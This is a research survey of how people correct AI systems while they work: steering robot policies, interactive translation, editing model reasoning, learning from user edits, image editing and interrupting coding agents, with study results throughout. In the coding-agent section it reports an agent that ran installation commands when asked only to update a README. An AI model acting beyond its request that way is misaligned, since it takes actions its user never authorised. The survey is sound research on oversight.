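The simplest way to use a click or sketch is to generate many paths and pick the one closest to it. This keeps the robot to movements the policy would have made anyway, but it fails if none of them is what the person wants. Guided diffusion changes the path as it forms, moving it at each denoising step partly in the policy's direction and partly in the direction that reduces ξ. If reducing ξ is given too much weight, the path can become a movement the policy never learned to carry out.

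Wang and colleagues' solution, stochastic sampling, repeats this combined move several times at each noise level before moving to the next. Guided diffusion approximates a sum of two distributions, one for what the policy would do and one for what the person asked for, so a path through a wall can score well because it matches the sketch. Stochastic sampling approximates their product, which is high only for paths that score well in both. In a simulated maze, where some sketches crossed walls, 6% of paths from guided diffusion collided, compared with 1% from stochastic sampling and 1% without steering. The paths from stochastic sampling were also closer to the sketches.

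The team then tried to redirect a real robot arm as it put a bowl in a microwave or a sink in a toy kitchen. The table shows how often the robot did what the person indicated and how often it completed its movement.

| Steering method | Input | Did what the person indicated | Succeeded at its movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38% (by chance) | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion, weak | Click | 37% | 82% | 32% |
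| Stochastic sampling | Click | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Replacing the start of the path | Nudge | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Nudging changed the robot's behaviour more reliably than the other methods, but it was the least reliable way to get the task done. When the robot did what the person indicated, it succeeded about a third of the time after a nudge, compared with about three-quarters of the time after a click with stochastic sampling. A nudge can leave the arm in a position that the demonstrations did not cover, the same problem that makes behaviour cloning fragile.

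The results also depend on which denoising steps are guided. In a simulated block-stacking task, guidance throughout all 100 steps made the robot choose the intended block 86% of the time, but only 15% of its movements succeeded. When the team switched guidance off for the last 50 steps, the robot still chose the intended block 83% of the time, and 84% of its movements succeeded. The early steps set the rough shape of a path and the later ones its details, so a person can direct the arm to a target during the early steps and leave the details of the movement to the policy.

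### Drawing on the camera image

Steering of this kind works poorly when the robot needs a movement that its policy would rarely produce, as often happens after a mistake. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second, smaller model to propose the movement. The person draws a line or marks a point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction. The smaller model turns this input into a draft of the next few actions, which the robot's usual policy then refines.

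To train the small model, the team recorded 500 trajectories of a robot moving around without a particular task. For each moment, software projected the path the gripper took next onto the camera image. This path served as the line a person would draw to request that movement, so nobody had to draw lines by hand. The team also made small random changes to the lines to prepare the model for imprecise drawing.

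The refinement step mixes the draft a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − γ)a + γε

The policy then removes the noise. If γ is 0, the robot carries out the draft unchanged, and if γ is 1, none of the draft remains and the policy acts alone. RoboPrompt starts with a low γ and raises it each time the robot plans its next few actions, so control passes gradually from the person to the policy. This formula alone makes the handover too abrupt, because even a few denoising steps can change the draft a lot. The system therefore also runs the denoising backwards from the draft to find noise that leads back to it, and blends that noise with fresh random noise.

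Zou and colleagues tested RoboPrompt on three policies without retraining them to accept such input. The policies were a small diffusion policy, the vision-language-action model π0.5, and FastWAM, a world-action model, which is a newer type. The robot had to pick up a slice of bread and put it in a pot or in the left or right slot of a toaster. The steered figures below are averages over the three targets.

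| Policy | Task progress alone | Task progress with steering | Corrections per attempt | Corrections followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 79.9% | 2.6 | 99.4% |
| Diffusion policy | 46.5% | 64.7% | 4.2 | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.3% | 3.0 | 100% |

A correction counts as followed if the robot moved in the indicated direction, which is much easier than completing the task. FastWAM followed every correction but made the least progress. A correction can direct the gripper toward the toaster, but the policy still has to fit the bread into the slot.

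The steered attempts can also serve as training data, much like takeovers in HG-DAgger. After two or three rounds of retraining, π0.5's success rate rose by an average of 15.5% across three tasks, and corrections per attempt fell from 2.86 to 1.60. On the toaster task, the three policies improved by an average of 21.3%, and corrections fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

Some successful attempts were not worth copying because steering can leave hesitations and detours in the recording. RoboPrompt keeps only attempts that resemble an expert demonstration and do not take much longer. On each of three tasks, training on 20 attempts chosen this way led to more progress than training on 20 successful attempts chosen at random.

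Six newcomers tried the system after a five-minute introduction. They made about as much progress as experienced users but needed more corrections, because experienced users could see failures coming. This is encouraging for a tool meant to replace remote-control equipment, although each newcomer made only five attempts at one task. The policies still depended on such equipment, since each task began with 100 remote-control demonstrations.

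Drawing suits policies that refine a whole movement at once. Some vision-language-action models instead generate actions one token at a time, as a language model generates text. For these models, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts tokens derived from the user's input into the sequence. Like a nudge, these tokens fix the beginning of the movement, and the model generates the rest.

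### Spoken corrections

A person can correct a robot with words without touching it or using a screen. But words don't translate directly into motor commands, so early systems put a layer of simple instructions in between. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to work in two stages. It first predicts a language motion, such as "move arm forward", from the camera image and the task ("close the pistachio jar"). It then predicts the action from the image, the task and the language motion. If the language motion is wrong, a person can type or say a different one, and the second stage carries it out.

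The same words can produce different movements. In one task, "move arm left" made the robot move a packet of oatmeal over a bowl, and in another, fit a lid onto a jar. The person therefore gives only a rough direction, and the model works out the precise movement. Software derived more than 2,500 language motions from recorded arm movements, so nobody had to label the training data by hand.

RT-H learns from corrections by retraining only its first stage, which chooses the language motion. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks. For comparison, they collected the same number of episodes in which a person took over by remote control from RT-2, an earlier model without language motions, and retrained it with Intervention Weighted Regression. Retraining lowered RT-2's average success rate from 25% to 13%. RT-H started about 15 points above RT-2 and finished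 about 50 points above it, which implies that RT-H gained more than 20 points.

The researchers suggest that remote-controlled movements differed too much from RT-2's training data, whereas RT-H's corrected movements still came from its own second stage. They also note that 30 episodes and one round of correction may have been too little for RT-2. Mandlekar and colleagues had good results with the same weighting method when they trained small policies on one task at a time, so RT-2's decline does not show that takeovers are a poor source of data in general.

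RT-H's corrections describe movements of the arm, gripper or base. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets people speak more freely, with corrections such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". A high-level policy chooses an instruction roughly every four seconds, and a low-level policy carries it out. A person can say "stop" and give a correction, which replaces the high-level policy's instruction.

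The system stores her words with the camera images, starting two seconds before she spoke to allow for her reaction time. It later trains the high-level policy to give the same instruction in similar situations, and leaves the low-level policy unchanged. This is HG-DAgger, except that she corrects the robot with sentences instead of movements.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials per evaluation. Live corrections raised success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage. After training on the corrections, the robot's success rates without human help were still 15 to 45 points higher than at the start. It had begun to correct itself, for example by opening the gripper wider before trying to grasp again.

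A person who can say anything at any time is close to an ideal high-level policy, yet she did little better than the retrained one, because most of the remaining failures came from movements that the low-level policy could not perform well, whatever the instruction.

### Whether current models follow worded corrections

A vision-language-action model accepts written instructions, so a person could try to correct it by adding text to the task description. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in simulation with five recent models in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*. They collected failed attempts and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a correction for each one. Of 50 corrections checked, 44 matched what had gone wrong. They then reran each failed attempt in one of three ways: with the correction, with the opposite advice, or with no added text but a different random seed.

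For the three general-purpose models, the correction rescued 12.8% of 390 failures, the reversed correction 11.8%, and the plain retry 28.2%. Part of the retry's lead may be luck, because only the retry had a new seed, and a model that ignores the correction is likely to repeat its failure with the old one. This does not affect the comparison between the correction and the reversed correction, which both used the old seed and differed by only one percentage point. For the two models designed to follow instructions better, the rates were 6.8% for corrections, 3.4% for reversed corrections and 11.2% for retries.

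Live guidance from a second model did not help either. When it gave guidance only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one point. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success fell by 13 points for the general-purpose models and by 17 for the others.

Park and colleagues suspect the training data, because a typical robot dataset attaches one sentence to a whole demonstration. The model can use that sentence to identify the task and rely on the camera for everything else. To test this, they added instructions for each segment of 43,771 demonstrations, such as which way the arm should move next, and retrained all five models. They then compared the robot's path after a correction with its path after the opposite correction. The retrained models moved the robot further in the requested direction after the original correction in about 84% of cases. Models given the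 same amount of extra training on the original sentences did so in about 53% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance.

This explanation also fits the systems from 2024. RT-H's training data had a language motion for every timestep, and Shi and colleagues had operators announce each skill aloud as they demonstrated it. Both policies were therefore trained on data in which the words changed while the task stayed the same.

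However, following a direction did not reliably lead the robot to complete the task. With the added instructions, corrections rescued 12.1% of failures, up from 5.9% with the original sentences, but plain retries rescued 14.4%. Many of these tasks do not depend on the correction, since another attempt may succeed without it.

The researchers therefore built tests in which the instruction contains information that the camera cannot provide. In one, an invisible barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and the text says which side is open. Whenever a robot picked up the carrot, it had passed over the barrier. In the others, the robot had to grasp a particular end of the carrot or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel. The retrained models did no better than chance on these. Their added instructions mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects or which side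 to approach from.

These results cover one simulated robot, short tasks and corrections written by a model, so corrections from people watching a real robot might work better. Newer systems are also designed to make words more concrete. Zou and colleagues describe π0.7, a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, in which a worded subtask first becomes an image of the desired result. The image could help with an instruction such as "put it on the far half of the towel", because it can show the exact position, but it is less useful for showing which way to go around the barrier.

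## Correcting text, images and video while they are generated

A text generator, unlike a robot, can discard everything after an error and write it again, so one small correction can change all the text that follows. Images have no equivalent of the first wrong word, but a person can still fix part of an image and have the generator redo the rest.

### Fixing the first wrong word

*Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022) reviews 70 papers on writing with AI. It distinguishes post-editing, in which a person revises a finished draft without further help from the model, from interactive editing, in which the model updates its text after each change. Machine translation commonly uses both.

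*An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents* (2019) describes the standard form of interactive editing. The system proposes a complete translation, and the user replaces the first wrong word from the left. The system keeps everything up to and including the new word, which is called the prefix, and writes a new ending. They repeat this until the user accepts the whole sentence. If x is the source sentence, p the prefix and s a possible ending, the system looks for the ending with the highest probability

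P(s | x, p) = P(p s | x) / P(p | x)

The denominator is the same for every ending, so this amounts to finding the most probable complete translation that begins with the prefix.

In an invented example, a system translates the German sentence "Sie saß auf der Bank und las". "Bank" can mean a bench or a bank, and the system first proposes "She sat at the bank and read". The user changes "at" to "on".

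| Translation | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| She sat at the bank and read | 0.40 | 0 |
| She sat on the bench and read | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| She sat on the bank and read | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All others, none starting "She sat on" | 0.20 | 0 |

The system now proposes "the bench", so one correction fixes two errors. In post-editing, the user would have to change both words. A model that writes one token at a time can do this without retraining, because it already predicts each token from the source and the tokens before it.

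When a user corrects a word, the correction also implies that the words to its left are right, since the user had to read past them to reach the error. It gives no information about the words to its right, so the system may rewrite a phrase that was already correct. *Easy Guided Decoding in Providing Suggestions for Interactive Machine Translation* (2022) avoids this by keeping the text on both sides of an error unchanged and regenerating only the words between. On two sets of test sentences, its method scored 10.87 and 8.62 BLEU points higher than the best earlier method of forcing given words into a translation. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

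Other systems relax the left-to-right order or require less typing. *TranSmart* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lets translators work on words in any order and reuses their earlier translations to avoid repeating mistakes. With *QuickEdit* (2017), the user only crosses out a few unwanted words. *Interactive-Predictive Neural Machine Translation through Reinforcement and Imitation* (2019) uses an agent-gated exchange in which the system asks the user to edit the words it is least certain of.

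### Interactive translation against post-editing

In *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested whether interactive editing saves work. They recruited 32 professional translators, half working from French to English and half from English to German. Each translated about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, slightly more than a normal day's work. The translators post-edited some sentences and translated others interactively. In the interactive mode, the system updated the rest of the sentence as they typed and offered menus of suggested words and phrases.

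| | French to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence, post-editing | 46.0 s | 51.8 s |
| Time per sentence, interactive | 54.6 s | 63.3 s |
| Estimated chance of winning a quality comparison, post-editing | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| Estimated chance of winning a quality comparison, interactive | 52.7% | 46.7% |

Interactive translation was 18.7% slower than post-editing in one language pair and 22.1% slower in the other. Quality was significantly better only from French to English, where the machine's drafts were already better. All the translators had post-edited before, but none had used the interactive mode. Many thought they could have matched their post-editing speed with practice, and the translators did generally get faster during the experiment. The result therefore shows more clearly how the interactive mode affects translators who are new to it than how it affects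 those who use it every day.

Green and colleagues also used the corrections to retrain the translation system, then counted how many edits people would still have to make per 100 words. From English to German, retraining on interactive corrections reduced this from 44.05 to 42.35, and retraining on post-edits reduced it from 41.05 to 40.34. The researchers conclude that a machine learns more from interactive corrections. But the larger gain depended on about 850 extra features, which they extracted from logs of the interactive sessions and did not have for post-editing. Without them, interactive corrections reduced the count only to 43.99, a smaller improvement than post-edits gave, so the advantage seems to come from the more detailed logs rather than from better corrections.

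### Marking errors instead of correcting them

A translator can also mark the wrong words instead of correcting them. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared marking with correcting, or post-editing. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on German machine translations of English talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes.

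To learn from the marks, the translation model maximises

Σ δₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

over the words yₜ of its own translation, where δₜ is +0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. This works like COACH, with a mark on a word in place of a trainer's score for an action. With corrections, the model simply learns to produce the corrected sentence.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 23.9 |
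| About 1,000 corrected sentences | 24.6 |
| About 1,000 marked sentences | 24.6 |
| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 24.1 |
| Random marks | 24.1 |

Making a fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as making all the marks, so marking gave better results for the same effort. In a small human evaluation, raters judged 64% of translations from the model trained on marks to be at least as good as the original model's, compared with 65.2% from the model trained on corrections. But the model trained on corrections produced more translations that were better than the original's (49.1%, compared with 43.0% for marks).

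These gains are weak evidence that locating errors helps. When Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the marks or corrections with a single score per sentence, based on the share of words the person had marked or changed, the results were almost the same, at 24.5 and 24.6. In the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, a score per sentence worked much better than one for the whole text. A single translated sentence may be too short for the location of an error to matter much.

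Marks also can't show that a word is missing or that the word order is wrong, and participants agreed less about how much of a sentence to mark than about how much to correct. But correcting led to unnecessary changes. Participants left 26% of sentences untouched when marking and only 0.3% when correcting. When they could choose, they marked 62% of the time, although six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting.

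### Editing a chain of reasoning

A reasoning model also writes its solution from left to right, so a user could correct the first faulty step and let the model continue from there. Users usually point out the error in a follow-up message instead. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then often admits the mistake and repeats it.

Ideally, a model would pause after each step for the user to confirm or correct it. Zhou and colleagues explain that current models have no built-in way to pause, because they generate a whole response in one go. A program around the model can imitate pausing by stopping the text after a step, showing it to the user, and then sending everything written so far back to the model. The obstacle is therefore more training and interface design than the model's ability. However, the user would have to approve many steps that were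 already right.

*Deep Interaction*, which came out in July 2026, lets the model finish first. It then works as follows:

1. The user edits the visible reasoning directly, as in a shared document.
2. Software compares the two versions and divides the text into the parts before, within and after the edit.
3. In the part before the edit, it removes filler phrases and hides the numbers. It highlights the edit itself. It deletes most of what follows, since later steps may depend on the error.
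4. A second language model rewrites the result as a short, clear guide.
5. The original model receives the question and the guide, and solves the problem again.

The model starts again instead of continuing from the edited step, so this is not true prefix correction. The researchers chose this design after finding that a model given the edited text often went back to its old, wrong continuation. The correction rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model fixed the step the user had targeted, fell by 23% without the processing in step 3 and by 18% without the rewriting in step 4.

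The table compares *Deep Interaction* with follow-up messages on three sets of questions. The third, STEM20K, has 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics and science.

| Share solved | ScienceQA | Gaokao-MM | STEM20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 89.1% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| After one round of messages | 94.3% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| After one round of edits | 97.1% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| After four rounds of messages | 98.1% | 88.9% | 80.4% |
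| After four rounds of edits | 99.1% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

On STEM20K, one round of edits corrected 45% of the failed attempts, while one round of messages corrected 24%. The researchers report a relative improvement of more than 25% in correcting errors. In mathematics, for example, the correction rate rose 17 percentage points, from 55.2% to 72.2%. Edits also used about 40% fewer tokens than messages, because the model did not have to reread the conversation.

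Most of these corrections came from a program that had the worked solutions. A real user would first have to find the error, which is often the hardest part, though a process reward model might help by flagging doubtful steps. The researchers compared the program with students on 200 questions that the model had initially got wrong. After four rounds, the students had led the model to the right answer on 172 questions and the program on 150, so testing with the program did not overstate how well capable people can correct the model. The results are weaker evidence about people who could not solve the problem themselves, and a model that follows edits more faithfully will also follow wrong ones.

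The choice of method matters less after several rounds. After five rounds in a separate comparison, *Deep Interaction* reached 96.8% and Interactive Reasoning 96.1%. All of these methods need a model that shows its reasoning.

### Learning lasting preferences from edits

A user who turns every summary into bullet points would like the system to learn that preference. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework for this kind of learning. In each round, the system writes a draft and the user edits it. The aim is to minimise the total edit distance over all rounds, where the edit distance for a round is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited version.

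Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged and keeps a list of preferences in plain words, which the user can read and change. For each new document, it does the following:

1. It finds the most similar earlier documents and combines the preferences stored with them into one description.
2. It adds this description to the prompt and writes a draft.
3. If the user changes very little, it stores the same description with the new document.
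4. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

In the tests, GPT-4 simulated a user with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The table shows total edit distance over 200 rounds.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
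| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, updated each round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference, given in advance | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and 73% for emails. For summaries, learning a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suits film reviews doesn't suit encyclopedia articles.

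Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested whether simulated users are a fair substitute for people. They used two simpler learning methods. One showed the model the five most recent edits, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a system that didn't learn after just one round, then stopped improving. With 30 people, only the running list led to a significant improvement over ten rounds. All eight people in the running-list group seemed to have cut sentences without rewriting much, which the researchers read as a sign of fatigue, so fewer edits may mean that the user has given up rather than that the draft has improved.

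People's edited summaries for children were also shorter, averaging 88 tokens compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. The system recorded that one user had shortened a text "significantly", but not the lengths, so its later summaries were no shorter. Of the 64 people who finished, the researchers excluded 34 for working too fast or leaving the first summary unchanged, as real users may well do.

### What an edit tells the model

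CIPHER puts preferences in the prompt, but edits can also be used to retrain the model. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that an edit provides three kinds of training data. The edited text y′ is an example to imitate. The draft y and y′ form a pair in which the user prefers y′. The edit distance between them is a penalty that reinforcement learning could minimise. They analyse all three mathematically but test only the first two.

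To learn from the pairs, they use a common method called DPO (Direct Preference Optimization). For each prompt x, it maximises

log σ(β [log (π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. This raises the probability of the edited text relative to the draft.

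The choice between imitation and DPO depends on how thoroughly people edit. Imitating the edited text makes sense if the user rewrites the draft until it satisfies all her preferences, but a hurried user fixes only one or two things, so the result is better than the draft but may still be poor. Misra and colleagues simulated both kinds of user with a language model. They trained on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails, then tested each model with a thorough user. The table gives the edits needed per word of draft.

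| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, hurried | Emails, thorough | Emails, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped with summaries when the training edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were hurried. Jain and colleagues found the same problem with improved robot paths. No method was best in all four cases. The last method tries the three trained models on the current user and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the fewest edits. That makes it a safer choice when nobody knows how thorough the users are, although the combined model came about as close to the best method in its own worst case.

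Some edits should not become training data. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 medical notes that a commercial product had drafted from recordings of consultations. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited, the clinician added information the model did not have, such as something the doctor saw but nobody said aloud. These additions are correct, but the model cannot derive them from its input, so training on them teaches it to write plausible details that it has no evidence for.

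Because real edits are confidential, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 create realistic ones from the hospital summaries that clinicians had written for 5,821 admissions. After training on all the edits, three small language models covered more of what clinicians had written but made more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Using GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported edits before training largely prevented the drop in accuracy and kept much of the improvement in coverage.

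Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original for nine. The filter therefore doesn't need to be perfect, since for one of the three models it matched clinicians' judgments on whether the records supported an edit only 78% of the time.

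### Editing part of an image

Most image generators remove noise step by step, like the diffusion policies that control robots. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes training methods that treat the denoising steps as a rollout and the generator as the policy. People can rarely judge a single step because the early images are mostly noise, so they usually edit a finished image instead. The system adds noise to that image again and repeats the denoising under a constraint.

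For a regional edit, the user marks an area and describes what should appear there. After each denoising step, the system combines two images:

x ← m · g + (1 − m) · o

Here g is the image the model has just produced, o is the original with the same amount of noise added, and m is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it. So the system restores the surroundings at every step, much as interactive translation keeps the prefix. Because the model's input includes the surroundings, it can match their colours and continue their lines when it fills in the area.

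The constraint can also preserve too much. If someone marks a lamp and asks for a vase, the lamp's glow on the wall stays, because the wall lies outside the marked area. With a little added noise, the model can change textures but not shapes, and with a lot it can change the whole composition. RoboPrompt's γ controls the same trade-off between keeping a person's draft of a movement and letting the policy replace it.

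### Dragging points and drawing paths

Words and marked areas are clumsy tools for moving something slightly to the left. In drag editing, the user places one point on the object and another where that point should end up. A common method adjusts a partly noisy version z of the image in small steps. At each step it reduces

‖F(q + d; z) − F(q; z₀)‖ + λ ‖(1 − m) · (z − z₀)‖

where z₀ is the version before the step, q is the current position of the point, and d is a short move towards the target. F(q; z) describes what the model detects around position q in z. The first term is small when whatever was at q now appears slightly closer to the target. The second penalises changes outside an area m that the user may mark, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The method then finds where the point has moved to and repeats the process. When the point reaches its target, ordinary denoising finishes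 the image.

A drag specifies where one point should go, but not how the rest of the picture should change. If a user drags the tip of a nose to the right in a portrait, the head could turn, the whole person could move over, or the nose could grow longer. All three put the tip where the user wanted it. The user can rule some of them out by marking only the head as editable or by adding fixed points on the ears, but this takes more work.

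For video, the user can draw a path for an object to follow. Developers can train a generator to do this without hand-drawn paths by using software to track points through existing videos and giving the model these tracks as an extra input. Paths can be ambiguous. A leftward path drawn on a car probably means that the car should drive left, but the same path drawn on a tree probably means that the camera should turn right.

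*Trajectory as Creative Intent*, a 2026 taxonomy, covers tools of this kind for images, video, 3D scenes and human motion. It classifies them by what they produce, how they represent the path, how they connect it to the content, and how they divide control between the person and the AI. In all of them, the AI only carries out the path as a spatial command, without working out the user's intention with her or making suggestions. When a path is ambiguous, the tools require more input from the user instead of interpreting what she has already drawn. They also don't check the result and adjust it. The usual tests give more weight to accurate positions than to creative quality.

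Bajcsy and colleagues tested robots that interpreted a person's input and so risked inferring things she did not mean. A tool that follows a path literally is easier to predict, which may suit a professional who knows what she wants, but it is less helpful to someone who is still deciding.

### Choosing over several rounds

PASTA (Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-image Agent), a system from researchers at Google, is designed for users who are still deciding what image they want. The user types a short request, and PASTA expands it into several more detailed prompts and shows the resulting images. The user then picks the image they like best, and PASTA uses that choice to write the next set of prompts.

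PASTA is trained with reinforcement learning, treating the whole session as one trajectory. A value function estimates how satisfied the user will eventually be, so the system can offer varied images early on to learn the user's taste, even if some are unlikely to please. To get enough training data, its developers recorded human raters' choices over several rounds and used these and other data to build simulated users with different tastes. Human raters preferred PASTA's results to those of the comparison methods.

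Choosing between images is easy but conveys little information. A choice among four images provides at most two bits, so five rounds provide at most ten. That can be enough to tell whether someone wants a photograph or a watercolour, but dragging would be a quicker way to move one tree slightly to the left.

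## Correcting software agents during a task

Software agents edit files, run commands and contact other computers. Some of these actions are hard to undo, whereas a user can inspect the output of a text or image generator and throw it away. Users mostly correct agents in plain language, either while the agent works or in their next message.

### Where a person can step in

A software agent combines a language model with a program that carries out its requests. The user sends a message, and the model replies with text and usually one or more tool calls, such as "open this file" or "run these tests". The program executes the calls, adds the results to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Everything from the user's message to that last reply is one turn.

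Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford dataset of real coding sessions, includes a session in which a developer asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The developer stopped it and resent the request word for word. The table shows this correction and the other ways a developer could have stepped in.

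| Way to step in | When it takes effect | In the README session |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan | Before the first action | Cross out the installation |
| Refuse an action | Before that action | Reject the first installation command |
| Send a steering message | After the current action, in the same turn | Say "only edit the README" |
| Queue a message | After the turn | Too late to prevent the installation |
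| Stop the run | At once | What the developer did |
| Return to a checkpoint | After the mistake | Go back to the start, though installed software might remain |

Steering messages reach the model after a delay. In an example from GitHub's documentation, a user asks an agent to rebuild a login system with sessions, one way of keeping people logged in, then writes while the agent is working, "Actually, use JWT tokens instead of sessions". The software queues this message and adds it to the conversation just before the next call to the model. The turn continues, and the model receives both the new instruction and the work it has already done.

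Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, also waits for a safe point rather than interrupting an action in progress, and it delivers multiple steering messages together. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can run all the tool calls in the model's latest reply before it checks for messages. If the reply contains three commands, a warning sent during the first may arrive only after the third. Steering therefore suits a change of direction, but a user who sees a destructive command has to stop the run.

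According to Anthropic's support pages, pressing Escape in Claude Code interrupts the model, and pressing it twice opens a menu of earlier points in the session. Returning to one of these points works like Rollback for robots and has the same limit.

An agent is easiest to correct at the planning stage, because it has not changed anything yet. Users seem to know this, since the tool call that ends planning makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

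Web agents offer similar controls. Magentic-UI, which Microsoft released in 2025, lets the user edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. CowPilot, a browser extension from the same year, proposes one action at a time, which the user can reject or replace with a different one. In a small test on five websites, people working with CowPilot completed 95% of their tasks and performed 15.2% of the steps themselves. That share is the same kind of measure as a robot's intervention rate, but web users have more time to decide whether to take over because the page usually stays the same while they think.

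### How often people step in

SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public software projects, recorded up to September 2026. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to the code they committed. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns they pushed back, which means they answered a finished turn with a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work.

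The two rates differ partly because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so the agent had often finished before the user could see that anything was wrong.

The 46% includes pushback from users who had changed their minds, so it is not an error rate. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label the messages. On 100 messages that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 79 times on whether a message was pushback. The true rate could be several points higher or lower, but people clearly correct coding agents far more often after a turn than during one.

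People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that after enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned off approval completely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose over that range, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

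Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions among experienced users as a shift from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. The rise therefore does not show that experienced users supervise more closely overall.

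An interruption also doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. RLIF, the robot learning method that penalises whatever led to a takeover, would wrongly penalise the agent in at least these last three groups, which make up nearly a fifth of interruptions.

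### When the agent asks first

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, which is equivalent to an agent-gated takeover. The two studies seem to conflict on how often this happens. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising but do not explain it.

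The most likely explanation is that the studies counted different things. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions, and Baumann and colleagues use a call to this tool as their example of a request for clarification. Their full dataset contains 8,601 such calls for about 229,000 user messages, or 3.8 per 100, which is close to the rate they report. If they counted only these calls, they missed every question the model asked in ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic's method would include such questions, because it had Claude read the sessions and judge why each turn stopped.

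The studies also cover different users and dates. Anthropic studied Claude Code users in general in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat covers volunteers who work on public code, mostly with later versions of the software. The interruption rates are nevertheless similar, at 4.5% in SWE-chat and 5% to 9% in Anthropic's data. Interruptions are easy to record consistently, which is another reason to suspect that the studies define a question differently.

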